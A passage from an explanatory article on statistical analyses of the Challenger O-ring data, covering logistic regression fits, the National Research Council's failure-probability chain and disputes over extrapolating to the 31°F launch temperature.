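The reply defends the engineers on the grounds that they lacked the data, had tried in good faith to get it, and had done what they could to reduce the danger. Thompson, for example, had proposed thicker shims, the metal pieces that tighten the joint, and Thiokol adopted them. The engineers had also convinced their own managers to oppose the launch before NASA objected. The lack of data is a weaker defence for the months after flight 51-C, when the engineers suspected that cold was a problem and could have pressed harder for the temperatures. But NASA had the same time to investigate, and the engineers were the ones who raised the alarm.

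The authors accept that the engineers could have given a better presentation, but they argue that its flaws do not make the engineers responsible for a launch they had advised against.

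## Statistical estimates of the risk at 31°F

Statisticians have studied whether the cold flights really did worse and how dangerous a colder launch would be. With a graph, viewers can judge the first only by eye, and they get no figure for the second.

The first can be calculated by hand. Seven of the 23 flights with recovered boosters had damage in their field joints, and the four coldest flights were all among those seven. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, and 35 ways to choose four from the seven with damage. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all have it would be 35/8,855, or about 0.4%.

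This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the choice to stop at the four coldest flights depends on already knowing that the fifth had no damage. The result also depends on counting 41-C as damaged, though it had only heating. Without it there are six damaged flights, including the three coldest, and the chance rises to 20/1,771, or 1.1%, which still makes luck a poor explanation.

### Fitting a curve to the flights

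Logistic regression needs no cut-off, because it uses the temperature of every flight. If p is the probability that a field joint suffers thermal distress at joint temperature t, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of distress, and its logarithm changes linearly with temperature. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If b is negative, distress becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Analysts usually choose a and b by maximum likelihood, taking the values that make the observed damage most probable.

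Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley applied this model to the shuttle in 1989, treating each flight as six separate trials, one for each field joint. Simonoff, in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999), fits the same kind of model for a statistics class, using nine distressed joints out of 138. He gets a = 5.085 and b = −0.1156, so each extra degree lowers the odds of distress by about 11%. If temperature had no effect, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 1.4% of the time.

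On this curve a joint has a 26% chance of distress at 53°F and a 3% chance at 75°F. At 31°F the log-odds are 5.085 − 0.1156 × 31, or about 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. That would mean distress in about five of the six joints. But the 95% confidence interval from the same fit runs from about 16% to 99%. The data show fairly clearly that cold raised the risk, but the size of the effect at 31°F is very uncertain.

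The model treats joints on the same flight as independent once the temperature is known. That assumption is doubtful, since the joints share a launch and much of their history, and both 51-C and 61-A had distress in two joints. The 1989 paper therefore also used a version that records only whether a flight had any distress. In that version the odds of distress increase by a factor of about 1.3 for each degree the temperature drops, so the temperature effect does not depend on counting joints separately.

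One warm flight, 61-A, strongly influences the curve. It had distress in two joints at 75°F, where the model predicts almost none. When Simonoff leaves it out, the slope steepens to −0.177 and the estimate at 31°F rises to 0.96. Dropping the flight because it fits badly would be hard to defend. A better reason is that 61-A had blow-by without erosion, so removing it limits the analysis to erosion, although this excludes blow-by, which the engineers feared most.

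The two estimates also contradict each other. Erosion is one kind of thermal distress, so it cannot be more likely than distress of any kind, yet the estimated probabilities are 0.96 for erosion and 0.82 for any distress. The curves are consistent within the temperature range of past flights and conflict only when extrapolated to 31°F.

The higher pressure of the leak check was the other suspected cause of erosion. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), modeled erosion in the field joints using both temperature and leak-check pressure. The temperature slope was −0.17, with a 90% interval from −0.28 to −0.06. The pressure effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

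The analysis does not rule out an effect of leak-check pressure on erosion, because the interval for that effect is very wide. Raising the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch could have cut the odds of erosion to a sixth or multiplied them by eleven. Temperature still matters after allowing for pressure.

### From damage to disaster

Some teaching material treats the probability of damage as the probability that a seal fails. *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, by the economist Robert Dixon, puts the chance of seal failure at launch close to 100%. Simonoff also calls his estimate of 0.96 a probability of O-ring "failure". But every damaged field joint on earlier flights had held, and so did five of Challenger's six. If each joint had had a 96% chance of leaking, it would have been almost impossible for five of the six to hold.

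To get from damage to disaster, the National Research Council multiplied a chain of probabilities for one joint at 31°F:

| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The primary O-ring erodes | 0.95 | Fitted curve, at a leak-check pressure of 200 psi |
| Gas also blows past it | 0.292 | 7 of 24 eroded primary O-rings |
| The secondary O-ring then erodes | 0.286 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| The eroded secondary fails | Unknown | No failures before Challenger |

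The council assumed that a failed joint would destroy the shuttle. The probabilities of the first three steps multiply to 0.079. If the probability of the last step is 0.25, each joint has about a 2% (0.0198) chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the six fails is 1 − (1 − 0.0198)⁶, or about 11%.

The 0.25 is only an example, and the estimated risk depends heavily on it. A value of 0.1 gives a risk of about 5% for the flight, and a value of 1 gives 39%. The council suggested that experts choose this value from engineering evidence, such as Boisjoly's "jump ball" warning. An earlier assessment had rated the chance of the secondary failing as low in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, medium up to 330 milliseconds, and high after that, so the risk depends on how soon the gas gets through.

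With the last step fixed at 0.25, the council's 90% interval for the flight runs from 1% to 12%. The main estimate of 11% is oddly close to the top. Two cases out of seven are compatible with a true rate well above 0.286, so the upper limit is probably too low. The council presented the calculation only as an illustration of the method.

The third step also uses a loose definition of erosion. Of its two cases, the secondary O-ring eroded in the nozzle joint on 51-B but was only heated in the field joint on 51-C. A NASA tally of 171 field joints lists no eroded secondary O-rings. Counting one case in seven instead of two would cut the estimate from 11% to about 6%.

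The second step is probably wrong in the opposite direction. In field joints, blow-by and erosion tended to occur together. Gas got past two of the seven primary O-rings that had eroded, but only two of the 131 that had not. Multiplying the overall rates of erosion and blow-by, as if they were independent, would therefore have badly understated how often both happened in the same joint.

The council took this as a hint that erosion might cause blow-by. The causation could also run the other way, since escaping gas speeds up erosion. The direction matters when predicting a cold launch. If blow-by starts with a ring that is slow to seal, cold should make it more likely, and a fixed rate of 0.292 is too low for 31°F.

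The council found no significant effect of temperature on blow-by among eroded rings, but 17 of its 24 cases came from nozzle joints, which were built differently. Among the seven field joints, both cases of blow-by were on 51-C, the coldest flight, and the five eroded joints on warmer flights had none. Seven joints are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what the engineers' theory predicts. If every eroded joint at 31°F also had blow-by, the council's chain would give a risk of about 34%.

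Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also extended their analysis from erosion to catastrophic failure. They estimated the risk at 31°F to be at least 13% and said that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. A 13% risk for six joints means about 2.3% for each. Glydon uses the same figure in a school mathematics exercise, in which each joint works with probability 0.977 and all six work with probability 0.87.

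The council's figures give both of these results if the last step has a probability of about 0.29. Its curve puts the chance of erosion per joint at 95% at 31°F and 13% at 60°F, and the remaining steps then give a 2% risk for a flight at 60°F. By the same calculation, keeping to the 53°F limit that Thiokol first recommended would have cut the estimated risk by more than half, but only to about 5%.

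The 1989 paper expressed the uncertainty in the risk as a distribution of possible values. For 31°F, the mean is at least 0.16 and the median at least 0.13. For 60°F, the abstract gives a mean of 0.004 and a median of 0.02. These two figures are probably swapped, because the mean is normally larger than the median when most of a distribution lies close to zero and a long tail stretches upward.

For comparison, the council put the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for mature solid rocket motors at about one in 50, or one in 25 for a pair. That rate covers every kind of failure, whereas the 13% estimate covers only one way for a field joint to fail. The same chain predicts about 0.17 disasters in total across the 23 previous flights, so their clean record was likely even if the 13% estimate was right.

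### How far can the curve be stretched?

Challenger's joints were 22°F colder than on any earlier flight. In *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated with Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991), the statistician Michael Lavine questioned whether a logistic curve was reliable so far from the data. Dalal and Hoadley replied with a comment in the same journal.

*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes Lavine's approach. Lavine tried other S-shaped curves, then a method that assumes little more than that joints are independent and that erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. This method puts the probability of erosion at 31°F anywhere from 0.33 to 1. The lower figure matches flight 51-C, where two of the six joints eroded at 53°F. If erosion is no less likely at lower temperatures, the estimate at 31°F should be at least as high, and the flight record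 sets no upper limit on it.

Draper wanted a single estimate that allowed for uncertainty about the right curve. He took six models, gave them equal starting weights, and used Bayes' theorem to adjust the weights by how well each model fit the flight data. Three of the models used temperature alone, with different formulas for the S-shaped curve (the logit, the probit and the complementary log-log).

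| Model | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F | Weight after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.97 | 28% |
| Logit (ordinary logistic regression) | 0.90 | 29% |
| Probit | 0.85 | 30% |
| Logit with leak-check pressure | 0.88 | 6% |
| Logit with a squared temperature term | 0.54 | 6% |
| No temperature effect | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The first five models fit the past flights well and give nearly the same estimates between 53°F and 81°F, but they diverge at 31°F. Draper's weighted average is 0.88, the same as the mean that Dalal and colleagues obtained from one curve, but his 90% interval is wider, from 0.33 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1. Draper estimates that the original analysis implies about as much knowledge as testing three joints at 31°F would provide, while his own implies only about as much as testing one.

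The bottom row assumes that temperature made no difference, as some of the people involved in the argument on the night before launch believed. Under this model, with the council's later steps and a value of 0.25 for the last one, the risk to the flight would be about 0.6% instead of 11%. The flight record is strong evidence against this model.

Draper's own figures don't clearly support his claim that the extra uncertainty only strengthens the case against launching, because the average of the six models allows for lower probabilities of erosion as well as higher ones. If the probability of the last step is 0.29, even a probability of erosion of 0.33 gives a risk of about 5% for the flight, and a probability of 1 gives about 14%. The dispute over the erosion curve therefore changes the estimate by a factor of three. Changing the last step from 0.1 to 1 changes it by a factor of eight, and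 the probability of that step can't be estimated from a curve fitted to the flights.

A logistic curve also assumes that distress becomes certain if the joint gets cold enough. The *Tutorial* from KIPAC, an astrophysics institute at Stanford, suggests a formula that instead lets the chance of a flight with no incidents level off above zero in the cold. The rubber might behave like that, but only four flights launched below 66°F, so there is little evidence of where the levelling would start.

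Two papers from 2008 accept that the data cannot show which of these curves is right. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, separates uncertainty about the model within the range of the data from uncertainty beyond it. Flights can reduce only the first kind. For temperatures colder than any in the flight record, he offers sets of curves to suit a pessimistic or an optimistic decision maker. The choice of curve then becomes an explicit decision about how cautious to be, which seems right for a launch with seven people on board.

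In *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008) propose replacing logistic regression. In their method, experts meet as a group to judge how likely O-ring damage is and help extend the model to temperatures below that of the coldest flight. The method produces several probabilities of damage, each for a different assumed strength of the temperature effect, and the decision makers choose a value or a lower limit from these.

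The method lets engineers use what they know about cold rubber, which a curve fitted to flight data leaves out. Its weakness is that the experts on 27 January disagreed about how the cold would affect the rubber. The method would have made that disagreement explicit, but the group would still have had to resolve it.

### What could have been calculated before the launch

According to Draper, Dalal and colleagues used only data available on the night before the launch. Dixon likewise says that the decision makers had all the data he uses. But Boisjoly told Wujek in 1993 that the data had not been available before the accident, as Wujek reports in *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis* (1995), an exercise for engineering students. Both accounts can be partly right, because the weather records may have existed while the engineers had joint temperatures for only two flights.

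A logistic regression fitted to flights 51-C and 61-A alone would have been useless. Both had blow-by in two of their six field joints, so the curve would be flat.

Other parts of the calculation did not need temperatures. The rates of blow-by among eroded rings, and of secondary damage after blow-by, came from inspections of recovered boosters. Thiokol could have calculated these rates in the months before the launch and seen how readily an eroded ring could leak. It could also have asked its engineers to estimate the probability of the last step, since most of the evidence the council cites for it was already in Thiokol's documents. Nobody seems to have put together the complete calculation, with temperatures for all the flights, until after the accident.

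According to the 1989 paper, only a probability could have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. Cherry reprints the paper's introduction in *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching note.

Even with full data, an analyst could have made the wrong calculation. In his exercise, Wujek fits a straight line to the erosion depth on 22 flights and extends it to 29°F, which gives a loss of 0.025 to 0.105 inch. He considers this range wide enough to justify cancelling the launch. But the whole range is below 0.15 inch, the erosion depth at which an O-ring failed to seal in experiments the council cites. The managers, who were already relying on the margin for erosion, could have used his result to argue for launching.
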